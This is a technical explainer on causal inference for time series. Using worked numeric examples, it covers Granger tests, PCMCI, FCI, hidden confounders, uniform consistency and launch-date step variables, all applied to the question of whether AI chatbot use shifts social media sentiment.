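With 200 days of data, F is about 0.25/0.75 × 198 = 66, well above the 3.9 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about 0.38 to 0.62. With 2,000 days, it narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54. Because the true effect is zero, the additional data only makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

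Testing the opposite direction makes the result more misleading, because past anger does not help forecast AI activity and the analyst therefore finds a one-way arrow from AI to anger. The arrow's direction depends only on which series responds to news faster. If posts responded after one day and AI activity after two, the arrow would run from anger to AI.

Knowing yesterday's AI activity cuts the forecast's error variance from 2 to 1.5, so it is useful for predicting angry days. But a regulator who restricted the AI system would not reduce anger, because the AI activity doesn't cause it. Transfer entropy gives the same false positive, with a value of ½ ln(2/1.5), or about 0.14.

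Repeating the study on other platforms would not expose the mistake either. If news reaches chatbots before arguments on every platform, the coefficient will be 0.5 on every platform. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) makes the general point that a link that holds across settings may still be false when a hidden common cause acts in a stable way. It proposes looking for settings in which something has intervened on one of the series. In the example, an outage that stopped people using the chatbot would break the false link, because anger would stay the same.

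### Controlling for news with an imperfect index

In this example, controlling for an exact measure of news, *U*, reduces the coefficient on AI activity to zero. But in practice analysts use an index, such as a count of articles that mention politics, which includes trivial stories and misses important ones. Let the index be *W*(*t*) = *U*(*t*) + *v*(*t*), where *v* is unrelated noise with variance 1.

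The right lag is two days, because anger today reflects the news of two days ago. Regressing *Y*(*t*) on *X*(*t*−1) with coefficient *b*, and on *W*(*t*−2) with coefficient *c*, gives the equations

2*b* + *c* = 1

*b* + 2*c* = 1

so *b* = *c* = 1/3. Adding the control has only lowered the coefficient on AI activity from 0.5 to 0.33. Both *X*(*t*−1) and *W*(*t*−2) equal the same day's news plus an equal amount of noise. As far as the regression is concerned, AI activity is a second news index, as good as the first.

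In general, if the noise in the index has variance τ², the coefficient on AI activity is τ² / (1 + 2τ²). A much better index, with a noise variance of 0.1, has a correlation of 0.95 with the true news. Even that is not enough in a long study:

| | No control | Index with noise variance 1 | Index with noise variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on AI activity (true effect 0) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
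| Approximate F, 50 days | 16 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Approximate F, 200 days | 66 | 25 | 1.4 |
| Approximate F, 1,000 days | 333 | 125 | 7 |

Values above about 4 are significant at the 5 percent level. With the good index, the test avoids a false positive with 200 days of data but usually gives one with 1,000.

Granger discussed almost the same case in 1969, in which a hidden series drives another series and the data include two noisy measurements of the hidden one. He wrote that when both measurements are in the data, neither causes the driven series. This is wrong by his own definition, because dropping either measurement makes the forecast worse, just as dropping *X* does here. But he was right that the remedy is to measure the hidden series itself.

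Analysts can bring the coefficient on AI activity closer to zero by averaging several news indexes. If *k* indexes have independent noise of variance 1, the coefficient falls to 1/(*k* + 2), so reducing it to 0.1 takes eight indexes. Averaging doesn't remove errors that indexes share because they count stories from the same newspapers. In the example, controlling for news on any day other than *t*−2 leaves the coefficient at 0.5. Real news stories last for days, so a control at the wrong lag would help somewhat, but analysts usually need to include several lags.

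Better statistical methods can help when control variables act in complicated ways. Tan, Zanoria and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation*, simulated three series and three outside variables that affected them nonlinearly. Of the causal links that an ordinary VAR reported, 12.9 percent were false. Their method uses machine learning to remove whatever the outside variables predict, then looks for links in what remains. Of the links it reported, 4.7 percent were false. However, the simulation supplied data on all three outside variables. Their result linking the method's coefficients to Granger causality also assumes that the controls include every common cause.

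Other methods try to remove the effect of an unmeasured common cause. One of them, partial Granger causality, uses the correlation between the series' forecast errors on the same day. In the example there is no such correlation, because news reaches the two series on different days. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) says it is still unclear when partial Granger causality works and proposes a modified version.

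Elvira describes an approach that uses many series at once. If news affects posts about a hundred topics, the analyst can estimate its influence from what the topics have in common, then look for links in the variation that remains. This requires the AI system to affect only a few topics. If a popular writing aid changed the tone of posts about everything, the method would remove its effect along with the effect of the news.

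### People who post before a release

Effects come after causes, but people can react to something they expect. Suppose each day's AI activity follows a release schedule that users learn one day ahead, and they post about tomorrow's releases today:

*Y*(*t*) = 0.5*X*(*t*+1) + *n*(*t*)

Let *X* and *n* be unrelated noise with variance 1. Past values of *X* then don't help forecast *Y*, so a test of whether AI activity affects sentiment comes out negative. But yesterday's sentiment forecasts today's AI activity, with a coefficient of 0.4 and an R² of 0.2. An analyst would conclude that sentiment drives AI releases, even though sentiment is responding to releases that people expect.

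Carlson and Shephard (2026), in *When are time series predictions causal?*, assume that an outcome today cannot depend on what the suspected cause will be tomorrow. Analysts can often satisfy this assumption by dating the cause from the day people heard about a release instead of the day it came out. The estimate then covers the announcement and the release together, and it can be hard to tell when people heard. For example, analysts could date OpenAI's promise of more than 20 launches at its developer conference, but rumours about individual products may have started earlier.

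### Daily averages that hide hourly effects

Some effects are too fast for Granger tests on daily data. Grok usually answers within minutes, so any effect on a thread's tone is likely to begin the same day. Suppose AI activity in one hour changes the tone of posts in the next hour by β per unit, and activity varies independently from hour to hour. Of the 24 hourly effects that start on a given day, 23 occur that day and one occurs the next day. In daily averages, the coefficient on the same day's AI activity is 23β/24, and the coefficient on the previous day's is only β/24. A standard Granger test uses AI activity only from previous days, so it can detect only about 4 percent of the effect. Detecting that portion would take more than 500 times as many days of data as detecting the same-day relationship.

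An analyst could add same-day AI activity to the model, but a same-day correlation doesn't show which series affected the other. Granger noted in 1969 that if one series affects another after one time unit, and the analyst records both every two units, the effect will look instantaneous. Sampling too rarely can also change which causal arrows the analyst finds. Suppose a news story prompts calls to Grok an hour later, and Grok's answers change the tone an hour after that, with nothing lasting beyond the hour. An analyst who records all three every two hours will find an arrow from the story to the tone, and none to or from Grok.

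Hourly data would solve much of this, but outsiders rarely have hourly figures for chatbot use. Hourly averages of tone are also noisier because each covers fewer posts, and the analyst has to model how tone varies with the daily routines of the people awake. Even with hourly data, people can ask chatbots about a breaking story an hour before they start arguing about it on social media.

### Shared trends

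Two series that drift for unrelated reasons often look closely related. Chatbot use has grown for years, and anything else that rose or fell steadily over the same years will be correlated with it. Series with such trends are not stationary, and Granger showed that standard methods can be wholly misleading when applied to them, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's page *Clive W.J. Granger*.

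The usual remedy is *differencing*, or replacing each value with its change from the day before. This removes a steady trend, but it also hides slow effects, and persuasion by chatbots could well be slow. If chatbots lowered the average tone by 0.05 over a year, the daily change would be about 0.00014. If random variation in the daily average has a standard deviation of 0.02, that of its daily changes is 0.028, about 200 times the effect.

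Granger's answer to the problem was *cointegration*. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders without limit but some weighted combination of them stays stable, as when two prices drift together for decades. A test for cointegration can distinguish a lasting relationship from trends that coincide by chance. But two series are cointegrated even if a third drives the trend in both, so the test can't rule out a common cause.

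### Many lags and topics at once

Granger tests are quick to run, so people run many of them. An analyst who tests 50 topics against five measures of tone runs 250 tests, and at the 5 percent level about 12 will come out positive even if the topics and tone are unrelated. Trying several lag lengths and reporting the most striking result adds more false positives. Tan and colleagues explain that choosing the number of lags is difficult because too few miss real links and too many produce more false ones.

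The standard correction, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. The analyst sorts the 250 p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no relationship.) To keep the expected share of false positives below 5 percent, the analyst compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05/250, the next with twice that, and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

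This correction only guards against links that arise by chance. In the hidden-news example, an F of 66 has a p-value below one in a trillion, so the false link would remain significant even after a correction for millions of tests.

### What positive and negative results are worth

A positive Granger test shows that one series helps forecast another, given the other variables in the model. This is often useful even when the cause is unknown. For example, a platform that needs extra moderators on angry days can use chatbot activity to plan for them without knowing whether it causes the anger. De Kock and Hovy defend a different use, comparing communities with each other instead of treating each positive result as evidence of an effect.

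A positive result is weaker evidence of influence. Eichler (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, calls a series with such a result only "potentially" causal. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the result would be without a real effect. Suppose a real effect would produce a positive test 90 percent of the time, and news alone would produce one 80 percent of the time. Someone who initially gave a real effect a 50 percent chance should then raise that only to 53 percent. On a gardening forum, where political news has less influence on both chatbot use and tone, the same result would be stronger evidence.

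A positive result can also make an indirect effect look direct. If chatbot use changes the tone only by putting more AI-written posts on the platform, and nobody counted those posts, the test will show a direct link. Elvira points out that the effect is real even though it isn't direct.

Negative results help rule out simple causal claims. For example, a precise coefficient near zero is good evidence against the claim that every surge in chatbot use makes the next day's posts much angrier. Anyone defending that claim would have to explain what hid the effect.

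Sometimes they can. In the hidden-news example, suppose each unit of AI activity really did reduce the next day's anger by 0.5. News would push anger up just when AI activity pushed it down, the estimated coefficient would be exactly zero, and the analyst would miss a substantial calming effect. Poor measurement of AI use also shrinks the coefficient, by the factor

variance of true use / (variance of true use + variance of measurement error)

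so a measure with as much error as signal halves the apparent effect. For AI use in Reddit comments, where some detectors barely beat chance, the shrinkage could be much worse. And a negative result applies only to the lags the analyst tested.

### When a Granger test does identify an effect

*Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, one time series directly affects another if and only if it Granger-causes it. One condition is that the outcome is a function of its measured causes plus noise that is independent of all the measured series. Unmeasured news breaks this condition because it would be part of the noise and would be correlated with AI activity.

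Carlson and Shephard give a condition that is easier to relate to a platform. Take all the days with the same recorded history and the same current conditions. If the amount of AI activity on those days is unrelated to how sentiment would have turned out at any given level of AI activity, then the difference between two forecasts is a causal effect:

effect = E[*Y*(*t*+*h*) | history, conditions, AI activity = high] − E[*Y*(*t*+*h*) | history, conditions, AI activity = low]

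where E means the expected value and *h* is the number of days ahead.

This doesn't always require measuring every common cause. Eichler's conditions resemble the *back-door criterion*, under which blocking every route from a common cause to the suspected cause is enough. If news affected chatbot use only by sending people to a search engine that displays a chatbot link, researchers could use an exact count of those searches instead of measuring the news.

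The condition would hold if a company tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to offer its chatbot that day. In ordinary daily data, people choose when to use a chatbot, often because of the same news they are arguing about.

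## Constraint-based discovery when common causes are unmeasured

In the hidden-news example, a Granger test produced an arrow from AI activity to anger because both had an unmeasured common cause. Constraint-based methods use the same kind of data but combine many tests of independence, and some can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause. To determine whether it is, they usually need a third variable that affects AI activity and is connected with sentiment only through that activity.

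### The PC algorithm on three variables

The simplest constraint-based method is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Consider the earlier table of 100 days, which recorded news, chatbot use and anger. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent. All three pairs in the table are related, so all three links stay. Next it tests each pair again while holding the third variable fixed. Chatbot use and anger are independent given the news, so it removes the link between them, leaving

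chatbot use — news — anger

To add directions, the algorithm checks whether the middle variable, news, is a collider, meaning that the other two variables both affect it. If it were, chatbot use and anger would be unrelated overall but related once we held the news fixed. The table has the opposite pattern, so news is not a collider. Three graphs remain: a chain in either direction, or a fork with news as the common cause. All three imply the same independencies, so PC draws both links without arrows. Hasan and colleagues call such a set of graphs a *Markov equivalence class*.

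A collider does let PC infer the direction of arrows. In the earlier example of top comments, AI polish and humour were unrelated across the platform but negatively related among the top comments. If there are no hidden variables, only a collider produces this pattern, so PC would draw arrows from both to reaching the top.

With more variables, the same reasoning applies to whole paths. A path is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle variable we hold fixed. It is also blocked if it contains a collider and we hold fixed neither the collider nor anything it affects. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are *d-separated* and should be independent in the data. PC uses the independencies to infer the graphs that would produce them.

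### PCMCI and same-day effects

A Granger test on ten series with 14 daily lags has to control for all 140 lagged values at once, so it will miss many real effects. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, proposed PCMCI, which controls only for the variables that seem to matter. They developed it for climate research.

The first stage selects likely *parents*, or direct causes, for each series. For today's tone, it starts with all 140 candidates and drops those unrelated to tone. It then drops any that become unrelated once we hold the strongest remaining candidate fixed, then the two strongest, and so on until no more can be dropped. The threshold for keeping a candidate is lenient because losing a real cause is worse than passing a few false ones to the next stage.

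The second stage tests each lagged link while holding fixed the parents of both ends. For chatbot use *X* two days ago and tone *Y* today, it tests whether

*X*(*t*−2) is independent of *Y*(*t*), given the other parents of *Y*(*t*) and the parents of *X*(*t*−2)

Conditioning on the parents of tone removes associations that come from indirect paths or measured common causes. Conditioning on the parents of chatbot use as well accounts for persistence. Two slowly drifting series correlate by chance more often than standard tests are designed for, and this second set of conditions keeps false positives near the intended rate.

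Runge and colleagues show PCMCI's advantage on the well-understood link from Pacific sea temperatures to air temperatures in British Columbia two months later. After they added seven series that had no effect on those air temperatures, a test that held everything else fixed detected the link in 40 percent of runs, while PCMCI detected it in over 80 percent.

PCMCI considers only lagged links, so it would miss most of Grok's effect on a thread within a day. PCMCI+ adds same-day links (Runge 2026, *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*). It first selects lagged conditions, then tests same-day pairs while holding those conditions and various same-day variables fixed.

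A series' own past can sometimes show the direction of a same-day link, which time order cannot. Suppose people who used a chatbot yesterday tend to use it again today. If today's use affects today's tone, yesterday's use will be related to today's tone, but the relation will disappear once we hold today's use fixed. If tone affects use instead, yesterday's use will be unrelated to today's tone until we hold today's use fixed. PCMCI+ can use this difference to find the direction of the link. Without such persistence, it would leave an isolated same-day link undirected.

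### What the consistency theorem assumes

Runge proves that PCMCI+ finds the correct links, and every direction that the independencies determine, if every independence test gives the right result. (Runge corrected one step of the algorithm in October 2026, but the correction did not affect this result.) The proof also relies on several assumptions about the data, each of which is doubtful for a sentiment series.

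*Causal sufficiency* would require the data to include every news story, campaign event and platform change that moves both AI use and tone. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations of this assumption inevitable in real data. In the hidden-news example, PCMCI would draw the same false arrow as the Granger test, because the analyst can't hold news fixed without data on it. Runge and colleagues therefore say that "causal" must be understood relative to the included variables.

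Under the *causal Markov condition*, once we fix a variable's direct causes, nothing else helps to predict it except its own effects. If today's tone depends directly only on yesterday's news, AI use and tone, then once those are fixed, last week's news must add nothing to the prediction. This can hold for the news itself but fail for an inaccurate news index, because fixing the index leaves part of the news's influence in place. Runge's theorem therefore assumes that there is no measurement error. In simulations by Runge and colleagues, small measurement errors did little harm, but errors as large as the series' own random variation produced too many false positives.

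The *faithfulness* assumption rules out effects that cancel each other. If liberals and conservatives move in opposite directions, as Wang and colleagues reported for Reddit, everyone's average stance can stay flat. A platform can also cause cancellation deliberately, by adding moderators whenever a chatbot makes threads angrier. If this keeps the tone constant, chatbot use and tone will look independent. PCMCI+ requires only *adjacency faithfulness*, the weaker assumption that directly linked variables never look independent, but both cases would violate that too.

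*Stationarity* requires the same causal relations on every day of the series. A deployment is likely to violate this assumption, since a chatbot cannot affect tone before its release. Some methods allow for changing regimes, but PCMCI+ treats the whole period as one regime. It also assumes that the analyst has included long enough lags and has not selected data based on something the variables affect, for example by collecting only top comments.

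A missing link is more trustworthy than an arrow because, as Runge and colleagues point out, inferring that a link is absent does not require causal sufficiency, the assumption that all common causes are measured. An unmeasured common cause normally creates a dependence, and it can hide a real effect only by offsetting it. If AI use and tone are independent in a long, well-measured series, an analyst has some reason to doubt that AI use affects tone much there.

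### Methods that allow hidden common causes

The FCI algorithm (short for Fast Causal Inference) drops causal sufficiency but keeps the Markov condition and faithfulness. It removes links as PC does. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), it then has to run additional tests, because with hidden causes present the variables needed to separate a pair may not be direct neighbours of either one. Its output is a *partial ancestral graph*, in which the marks at the ends of each link show what the independencies establish:

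| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, directly or through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X, but X may cause Y, they may share a hidden cause, or both |
| X o–o Y | Undetermined |

A circle means that some of the graphs compatible with the data have an arrowhead there and others do not. A plain arrow from X to Y does not rule out a hidden common cause of both, so their correlation may still overstate or understate X's effect on Y. A double-headed arrow does not identify the hidden cause. Reiser (2022) notes in *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* that such methods cannot even determine how many hidden causes there are.

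On the hidden-news data, FCI would draw an o→ edge from yesterday's AI activity to today's anger, because time order rules out only the possibility that today's anger affected yesterday's AI activity. This edge is correct, though less informative than the Granger test's one-way arrow.

Analysts can supply other background knowledge by forbidding or requiring particular marks. The time-series versions of FCI build in two kinds, time order and the assumption that links repeat every day. tsFCI uses both, and SVAR-FCI also uses the repetition to remove more links. Gerhardus and Runge (2020), in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, found that SVAR-FCI misses many real links when series are persistent, because many of its tests leave the relationship too weak to detect. Their method, LPCMCI, identifies some causes early and holds them fixed in later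 tests, which makes real links easier to detect. They prove that it returns the correct partial ancestral graph for stationary data if faithfulness holds, no selection has taken place and the tests make no errors.

Another test of LPCMCI used three years of daily flow data from rivers in Bavaria, where geography shows which causal links are correct. Water from the Iller reaches the Danube at Dillingen within about a day. The Isar joins the Danube further downstream, so it cannot affect the flow at Dillingen, but the same rain feeds all three rivers. In most settings, LPCMCI correctly drew an arrow from the Iller to the Danube. It also drew a double-headed arrow between the Iller and the Isar, as expected from shared weather. In some settings, however, it wrongly drew an arrow from the Isar to the Danube at Dillingen. An analyst of AI use and sentiment has no similar independent knowledge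 of the correct links to check the results against.

*LUCID* (2026) describes a different approach, LCCI, which tries to recover the hidden causes themselves. It extracts hidden components from the measured series, keeps those that influence the whole system, and adds them to the data before running an ordinary discovery algorithm. A popular AI system might itself look like such a component, as it might in the approach Elvira describes.

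### An outside influence on AI use

Let *X* be AI use, *Y* sentiment and *U* hidden news. Suppose the analyst also has data on *Z*, which changes AI use but has no other connection with sentiment or news. An outage that stops people using a chatbot might qualify. Let *Z*, *U* and the noise terms *e* and *n* be independent with variance 1, and let

*X* = *Z* + *U* + *e*

*Y* = *bX* + *cU* + *n*

Here *b* is the effect of AI use on sentiment and *c* is the effect of news on sentiment. If *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, AI use affects sentiment and nothing else links them. If *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, only news links them. If both equal 1, both explanations are true. The correlations are:

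| | AI use affects sentiment | News affects both | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* and *Y* | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| *Z* and *Y* | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| *Z* and *Y*, holding *X* fixed | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| FCI's link, given time order | X → Y | X ↔ Y | X o→ Y |

The correlation between AI use and sentiment does little to show whether AI use shifted sentiment. It is 0.87 whether or not news also plays a part, and news alone could have produced the same number with different coefficients. An analyst without *Z* would have only this correlation, and FCI would return o→ in every case, or o–o if the order of events were also unknown.

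*Z* lets us distinguish the first two cases. When AI use alone affects sentiment, *Z* changes *Y* only through *X*, so *Z* and *Y* are correlated. The correlation drops to zero once we condition on the amount of AI use, because it makes no difference to sentiment whether *Z* or something else produced that use. FCI then identifies *X* as a cause of *Y*. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) lists this pattern, called Local Causal Discovery, among the valid methods of constraint-based discovery.

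When news alone links AI use (*X*) and sentiment (*Y*), *Z* and *Y* are unrelated across all days. Among days with equal AI use, however, they are negatively related, because when *Z* contributed more to that use, news must have contributed less. AI use is therefore a collider between *Z* and news. From this pattern, FCI rules out an effect of *X* on *Y*. Time order rules out an effect of *Y* on *X*, which leaves only a hidden common cause.

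If both explanations are true, *Z* and *Y* are related whether or not we hold *X* fixed. FCI cannot identify the explanation from this pattern, because the same pattern would appear if *Z* affected sentiment directly. FCI therefore links all three variables and leaves the circle at *X*. This is a problem for research on AI and sentiment, where the most realistic case is probably that AI use and shared news both affect sentiment.

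The analyst can still make progress by assuming something that FCI does not, namely that *Z* affects sentiment only through AI use and shares no cause with it. *Z* is then an *instrument*. Any correlation between *Z* and *Y* must come from the effect of AI use, and the size of the effect is

effect = covariance of *Z* and *Y* / covariance of *Z* and *X*

This ratio equals the true effect in all three cases (1, 0 and 1), whereas regressing sentiment on AI use would give 1, 0.33 and 1.33. But the assumption has to come from knowledge of how *Z* arose. If breaking news caused the outage, *Z* would share a cause with sentiment and the ratio would be wrong.

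If the order of events is unknown, FCI cannot establish from a single *Z* that *X* causes *Y*. Two unrelated influences on *X* can be enough, because *X* is then a collider between them and FCI can orient both of their arrows into *X*. If both influences also become independent of *Y* once we condition on *X*, the remaining link must point from *X* to *Y*.

### Yesterday's AI use as a substitute for Z

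Time-series methods can sometimes do without an outside *Z* by using earlier values of the same series. Suppose we add habit to the hidden-news example, so that half of each day's AI activity carries over to the next:

*X*(*t*) = 0.5*X*(*t*−1) + *U*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*)

*Y*(*t*) = *U*(*t*−2) + *n*(*t*)

Today's anger depends on the news of two days ago, which also raised yesterday's AI activity. AI activity two days ago came too early to reflect this news, so it is unrelated to today's anger. But it did influence yesterday's AI activity, and it becomes related to today's anger once we hold yesterday's AI activity fixed. This is the pattern in the middle column of the table. LPCMCI could correctly draw a double-headed arrow between yesterday's AI activity and today's anger, even though nobody measured the news.

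This works only because each day's news in the example is unrelated to the previous day's, whereas real stories run for days. If Monday's scandal is still news on Tuesday, Tuesday's AI activity already reflects the story that will make people angry on Thursday. Earlier AI activity is then related to later anger from the start, and the clue disappears. Analysts of political sentiment will therefore usually need a *Z* from outside.

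### No sample size is guaranteed to be enough

Even with a suitable set of variables, real independence tests make mistakes, and one might hope that enough data would make those mistakes rare. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, proved that nobody can say in advance how much data is enough. Their result concerns tests that can return "effect", "no effect" or "no conclusion", and two ways in which such a test can be reliable:

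- *Pointwise consistency*: for each possible truth, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks to zero as the sample grows.
- *Uniform consistency*: the highest probability of a wrong answer, across all possible truths, shrinks to zero as the sample grows. (For "no effect", this counts only truths in which the effect exceeds some chosen minimum size.)

Robins and colleagues show that when there may be hidden common causes, the Markov condition and faithfulness allow pointwise consistent tests but no uniformly consistent ones, except trivial tests that never give a definite answer. With pointwise consistency, the sample size needed for a given error rate depends on the truth the analyst is trying to find. Uniform consistency would provide one sample size that works whatever the truth is.

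The proof relies on effects that almost cancel. In one of the paper's examples, smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72, while a hidden common cause raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers the disease measure by 0.8. The correlation between smoking and disease is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, although smoking has a large effect. Faithfulness rules out this exact cancellation, but it allows the hidden cause to lower the disease measure by 0.79 instead, which makes the correlation 0.009. Detecting a correlation of *ρ* with 80 percent probability takes about 7.85/*ρ*² independent observations, or about 97,000 here. For any sample size, some coefficients make the correlation too small to detect.

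Near-cancellation can also create a false effect. Return to the example with *Z*, and suppose that AI use has no effect at all, but *Z* affects sentiment directly:

*X* = *Z* + *U* + *e*

*Y* = 0.5*Z* + *U* + *n*

Holding AI use fixed creates a negative relation between *Z* and news, as before, and the direct effect of *Z* exactly offsets it. *Z* and sentiment are therefore related overall but independent given AI use, so FCI returns AI use as a cause of sentiment. Changing 0.5 to 0.49 makes the data faithful, but the correlation that would reveal the mistake is only −0.007. Detecting it would take about 177,000 independent days of data, or nearly five centuries.

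Collecting more variables does not solve the problem. Robins and colleagues show that, for linear models with normally distributed variables, no test is uniformly consistent as long as hidden common causes remain possible, however many variables the analyst measures. They also show in their main examples that no confidence interval for the effect can both keep its stated coverage and shrink to the true value as the sample grows. Even measuring every common cause may not be enough. A common cause such as political news takes so many values that hardly any two days are alike, so the analyst has to assume that similar days behave similarly.

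### Stronger forms of faithfulness

With a few hundred days of data, a near-cancellation misleads causal discovery as much as an exact one. The traditional defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has zero probability if the coefficients are drawn from any smooth distribution, but this doesn't rule out near-cancellation, which has a nonzero probability.

Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, respond by ruling out near-cancellations as well. Under *λ-strong-faithfulness*, whenever the graph leaves some path between two variables open, their correlation must exceed a fixed threshold:

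|correlation of *A* and *B*, holding *C* fixed| > *λ*

This must hold for every pair *A* and *B* and every set *C* of other measured variables. If it does, FCI is uniformly consistent even with hidden common causes, however small *λ* is.

But a small *λ* requires a lot of data. With 365 independent days, an analyst can reliably detect correlations down to about 0.15, so *λ* would have to be at least that large. The writing aid from earlier shifts the tone of the posts it is used on by 0.10. If the share of such posts varies by one percentage point from day to day, this variation moves the daily average tone by about 0.001. If everything else moves the average by about 0.02, the correlation between AI use and tone is only about 0.05. Detecting that would take more than eight years of daily data, and assuming strong faithfulness with *λ* = 0.15 would mean assuming that the effect does not exist.

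Zhang and Spirtes also note that three independent causes of one variable cannot all have correlations above 0.58 with it, because together they cannot explain more than all of its variation. By the same arithmetic, if sentiment has 50 independent causes, at least one has a correlation of 0.14 or less with it. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) adds that real data can often violate strong faithfulness.

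Zhang and Spirtes also propose a milder assumption, the *k-Constraint*, under which a correlation must be at least *k* times the size of the direct effect. This allows weak effects and excludes only strong effects with weak correlations. The assumption is easier to believe, and they suggest that social scientists implicitly rely on something like it when they drop insignificant variables from a regression. But the algorithm must return "no conclusion" more often. The larger drawback for sentiment research is that, in general, the k-Constraint restores uniform consistency only under causal sufficiency.

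Later work weakens the requirement further. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) describes *k-triangle-faithfulness*, which applies a similar limit only within groups of three variables that are all linked to each other, but leaves more links without a direction. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* shows that a method that aims only to limit false links can do so under weaker conditions than triangle faithfulness, the condition on which *k-triangle-faithfulness* is based.

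Researchers still disagree about how much uniform consistency matters. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) argues that uniform consistency should be the standard because pointwise consistency is too easy to achieve and has not encouraged good algorithms. The case for pointwise consistency is partly Bayesian. Robins and colleagues explain that if an analyst assigns a fixed, non-zero probability to there being no hidden common cause, near-cancellations matter less as data accumulate, and the method converges on the truth. If that probability is very small relative to the sample size, the data may never settle whether a hidden common cause exists.

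The probability should be very small for chatbot use and political sentiment, because the same news clearly affects both. The Bayesian defence is more persuasive for a narrow community whose mood depends little on the news.

Robins and colleagues mention *sensitivity analysis* as one alternative, a way to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. If AI use has no effect, a hidden cause with a correlation of *r* with both AI use and sentiment will give them a correlation of *r*². To explain a correlation of 0.5, a hidden cause would need a correlation of 0.71 with each. For a correlation of 0.05, about what the writing aid would produce, it would need only 0.22, and a moderately important news story could easily be that strongly correlated with both.

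Randomization avoids the problem because hidden causes then don't influence who uses the AI system. Robins and colleagues point out that uniformly consistent tests exist for the resulting difference between users and non-users, so researchers can work out beforehand how many people they need.

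## Why one launch date is hard to separate from other events

Companies usually launch an AI system once and leave it running. To include a launch in a Granger test or a causal discovery algorithm, analysts code it as a step variable, which switches from 0 to 1 on the launch date. Because this variable changes only once in the series, any other event from the same week could explain a shift in sentiment almost equally well.

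### One change in hundreds of days

Researchers can check whether sentiment follows each rise in daily chatbot use, but they can make only one such check with a step variable, because it changes once, at launch. A longer series gives better averages for the periods before and after, but it still contains only one launch.

Even those averages are less precise than they look, because moods persist. Suppose the daily tone has a standard deviation of 0.02, and 90 percent of each day's deviation from the average carries over to the next day. An average over 90 such days is then only about as precise as an average over five unrelated days. The average tone in the 90 days before a launch will differ from the average in the 90 days after it by 0.02 or more about 9 percent of the time, even if nothing has happened.

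Step variables also make lags nearly useless. A step lagged by one day and the same step lagged by two days differ on a single day, so any finding about how quickly a launch took effect depends on that day's posts.

A launch also breaks the stationarity assumed by PCMCI and similar methods. They estimate relations from repeated examples, assuming that the same relations hold throughout the series, but a one-time launch provides only one example.

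### Two events two days apart

Suppose an election falls on day 91 of a 180-day series and an AI launch follows two days later. The election's step is on for the last 90 days and the launch's step for the last 88. For two steps that are on for *m* and *n* of *T* days, with *n* the smaller, the squared correlation is

*r*² = *n*(*T* − *m*) / [*m*(*T* − *n*)]

which here equals 88/92, or about 0.96. If a regression includes both steps, the overlap multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by

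1 / (1 − *r*²) = 23

and the standard error by 4.8.

The regression can separate the election's effect from the launch's only by using the two days between them. It estimates the election's effect by comparing those two days with the 90 before them, and the launch's effect by comparing the last 88 days with the same two. If an unrelated story makes the two days angrier by 0.02, the estimate of the election's effect on anger will be 0.02 too high and the estimate of the launch's effect will be 0.02 too low.

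If the daily standard deviation is 0.02 and days are independent, the standard error of the launch's estimated effect is 0.014, compared with 0.003 without the election. Ten years of data would leave the standard error at 0.014, because only two days would still separate the events. The events would have to be at least nine days apart, with nothing else happening in between, for the analyst to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 in this 180-day series.

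Leaving the election out of the regression makes the estimate of the launch's effect look precise again, but that estimate then includes 98 percent of the election's effect.

If an AI launch and an election fall on the same day, the step variables that represent them are identical, so the data determine only the sum of their effects. For example, a 0.06 fall in sentiment is consistent with the launch lowering it by 0.06 and the election having no effect, with the reverse, or with the launch raising it by 0.04 and the election lowering it by 0.10. The rival releases by Anthropic and OpenAI on 22 September 2026 would have the same problem in a daily series.

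*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) explains that the constraint-based PC algorithm can delete real links when one variable completely determines another. Two identical steps, one for each event, are an extreme example. Once we hold either step fixed, the other adds no information about sentiment, so PC can remove both links, as if neither event had any effect.

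### Pulses, adoption curves and measures of use

Analysts can make a launch easier to separate by giving its effect a different shape. A *pulse* is 1 for a few days and then returns to 0, which suits a burst of posts about a new product. An *adoption curve* rises as people start using the system, which suits persuasion and writing aids. The table shows how far each shape overlaps with the step for an election on day 91:

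| Assumed shape of the AI system's effect | Squared correlation with the election step | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse on days 91 to 93 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Adoption rising evenly for 60 days from day 91, then level | 0.67 | 3.1 |
| Step on day 93 | 0.96 | 23 |
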